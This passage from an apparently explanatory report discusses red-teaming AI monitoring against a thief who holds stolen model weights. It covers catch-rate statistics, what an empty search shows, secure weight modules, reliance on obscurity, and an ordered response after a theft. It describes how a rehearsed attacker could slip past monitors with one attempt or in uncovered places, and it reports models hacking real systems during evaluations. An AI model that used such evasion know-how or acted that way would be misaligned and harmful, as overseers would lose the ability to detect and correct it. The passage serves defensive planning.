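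The team should measure its best plan in fresh runs, not the runs it used to choose the plan. Suppose it tries 100 plans ten times each, and every plan has a 10% chance of getting past the monitor on each try. There is about a 72% chance that at least one plan will get through four or more times by luck, and so look at least four times better than it is. If the monitor catches a chosen plan in 20 of 100 fresh runs, the true catch rate is probably between 13% and 29%, and a cautious developer would use 13%.

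Part of the test has to include people, because a reviewer may notice a plan that gets past the software. The developer could mix the red team's records into real traffic, without telling the reviewers which ones they are, and count how many lead to the right response.

Gekker and colleagues write that no commercial red-teaming service can fully simulate the best-resourced states. They add that organisations often give red teams too few resources, restrict what they may attack, or have no way to ensure that the problems they find are fixed, which can create a false sense of security. They suggest government-run red teams, which can use real intelligence about attackers, and exercises in which attackers and defenders work together so that defenders learn from each attack immediately.

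Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming, and they disclose that it could profit from these recommendations. RAND had independent reviewers check the paper for this conflict of interest. Testing can also cause harm. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that Anthropic's and Meta's models hacked real systems during cybersecurity evaluations, and that all the incidents were tied to testing Irregular conducted.

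The developer also needs to protect the red team's results. A thief who had a list of attack plans that work wouldn't need to practise, so the developer shouldn't keep the list where someone who reaches the weights could find it. Outside reviewers can still see confidential material, as METR did for its review of the Opus 4.6 report.

### When the search finds nothing

A red team that finds no working plan hasn't shown that none exists. Assume the red team and the thief draw their plans independently from the same range of ideas, and the thief can test plans privately on a perfect replica. For the developer to be 95% confident that the thief has at most a 5% chance of success, the red team has to test about 58 times as many plans as the thief and find none that works. Against a thief with 500 tests, that is about 29,000 plans, and few red teams could come up with that many that really differ.

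It may be more practical to ask how good the red team's search was. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a serious weakness exists, and that the red team would find it 60% of the time if it does. If the team finds nothing, the chance that a weakness exists falls to about 29%. If the team would find it only 20% of the time, the chance falls to about 44%.

The developer can estimate that success rate by planting weaknesses in a test version of the monitor and seeing how many the team finds. If the team finds six out of ten, 60% is a reasonable guess, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 26% to 88%. Planted weaknesses may also be easier to find than real ones, because someone had to think of them in order to plant them.

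Two teams that don't talk to each other provide another check. If one finds ten weaknesses and the other finds eight, with four in common, the second team found 40% of what the first found. If the teams search independently, the second team's eight are probably about 40% of all the weaknesses, so there are about 20 in total, including about six that neither team has found. Teams with similar training tend to find the same things, which makes the estimate too low.

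The weaknesses a search finds are also evidence about those that remain. The METR tester found several new weaknesses in three weeks, which suggests that more time would have turned up others. A safety argument that cites a search should therefore state when it took place, how long it lasted, how many people took part, what access they had, and what they were still finding when they stopped.

### How much to plan for theft

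There is a good case for securing the weights first. A thief can use a stolen model for more than practising attacks on monitoring, and it can cause harm that no monitor inside the company will detect. Safeguards against theft also make every other defence in this section less urgent.

Gekker and colleagues propose a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that would hold the weights and do all the model's calculations inside. Outside software could send inputs and receive outputs but never read the weights. They suggest it should slow the model by less than 10%. But they report estimates that developing casings that resist state attackers would alone take 18 months to four years, and they think the full device is probably several years from production.

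*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that no leading developer can yet stop the most capable states from stealing model weights. Developers use their models in the meantime. Anthropic expects protection to get harder because it is adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and because models are improving faster than defences. Theft also becomes more attractive as developers close off other ways of extracting a model's abilities.

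Others would design oversight as if the weights had already been stolen. Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, gave cryptographers similar advice with his maxim that "the enemy knows the system". A system designed this way doesn't depend on noticing the theft, and it holds up better against insiders. But nobody has shown that a monitor can stay secure against an attacker who knows how it works, as some ciphers do. A developer that applied the assumption strictly might have to stop using its agents for much of their work, or rely almost entirely on hard limits.

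Anthropic's position in April was closer to accepting secrecy as protection while models are too weak to exploit the gaps in monitoring. This takes less work, and it is reasonable for the case Anthropic was considering, in which the model neither knows the weaknesses nor has feedback to practise with. Publishing the gaps would have helped attackers immediately, but it wouldn't have improved monitoring until someone fixed them. However, the argument depends on what the model can do alone, so it doesn't cover a model that gets its plan from a thief. There is also no natural warning when the argument stops being true.

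Obscurity may be an acceptable part of the defence for now on tasks where staff can reverse the damage and the model would have to act many times to cause it. If a single act could do lasting damage, the developer would do better to assume that someone has practised it.

### What to reassess after a theft

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that audit findings should list the assumptions they depend on and lapse automatically when one stops being true. They also want serious incidents to trigger a new review. A company could apply this to monitoring by stating in its safety argument that it assumes nobody outside the company has the weights. A theft would then suspend the argument without anyone first having to make the case for suspending it.

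A developer will often only suspect a theft, and cheap responses make sense at a lower level of suspicion than expensive ones. Suppose a theft would add ten percentage points to the chance of a $1 billion loss, an expected cost of $100 million. If changing and retesting the monitor costs $1 million and removes half of that risk, it is worthwhile once the chance of a theft exceeds 2%. If replacing the model costs $60 million and removes 80% of the risk, it is worthwhile only above 75%. These figures are invented, but the two thresholds would probably be far apart in practice as well.

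After a confirmed theft, the following order puts the most urgent decisions first:

1. Irreversible actions. The developer suspends the model's permission to do anything that one successful attempt could make permanent, or requires a person to approve each case. This shouldn't wait for the investigation, because the thief may already have finished practising.
2. What the thief has. The developer finds out which models' weights left, whether the monitor's weights, instructions or test results went with them, and the earliest date on which this could have happened. If it can't tell, it should assume that the thief has whatever was behind the same controls.
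3. The monitoring. It changes the details that the thief may know and fixes the worst weaknesses on its own list, starting with those that appear in any stolen document.
4. The logs. It reads the records again from the earliest possible date of the theft, using the changed monitor and people who know the projects. A clean result under the old monitor is weak evidence for this period.
5. The catch rates. It replaces the figures from ordinary tests with the red team's figures for a prepared attacker, wherever a rehearsed plan could have reached the model.
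6. The rest of the safety argument. Each premise that assumed an unprepared attacker needs a new defence or has to go.
7. The model. With the new figures, the developer decides whether to keep the stolen model, restrict it to certain tasks or replace it.

The sixth step would affect several parts of Anthropic's August argument that repeated attempts lead to detection and then to a successful response. An attacker who has rehearsed might need only one attempt. He could also choose a place that he believes the monitoring doesn't cover, where he is less likely to get caught. The last part of the argument is affected least, because staff who do catch him can still respond as before.

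According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic also claims the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, partly because few people would have a motive to try. A confirmed theft weakens that reason, so the developer would need to check the training data of later models more carefully, including models the thief never accessed.

The developer can decide separately for each workload when to return the model to normal work, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face incident. Tasks with firm limits and reversible effects can resume early, but those that relied mainly on the monitor should wait until the red team has tested the changed version.
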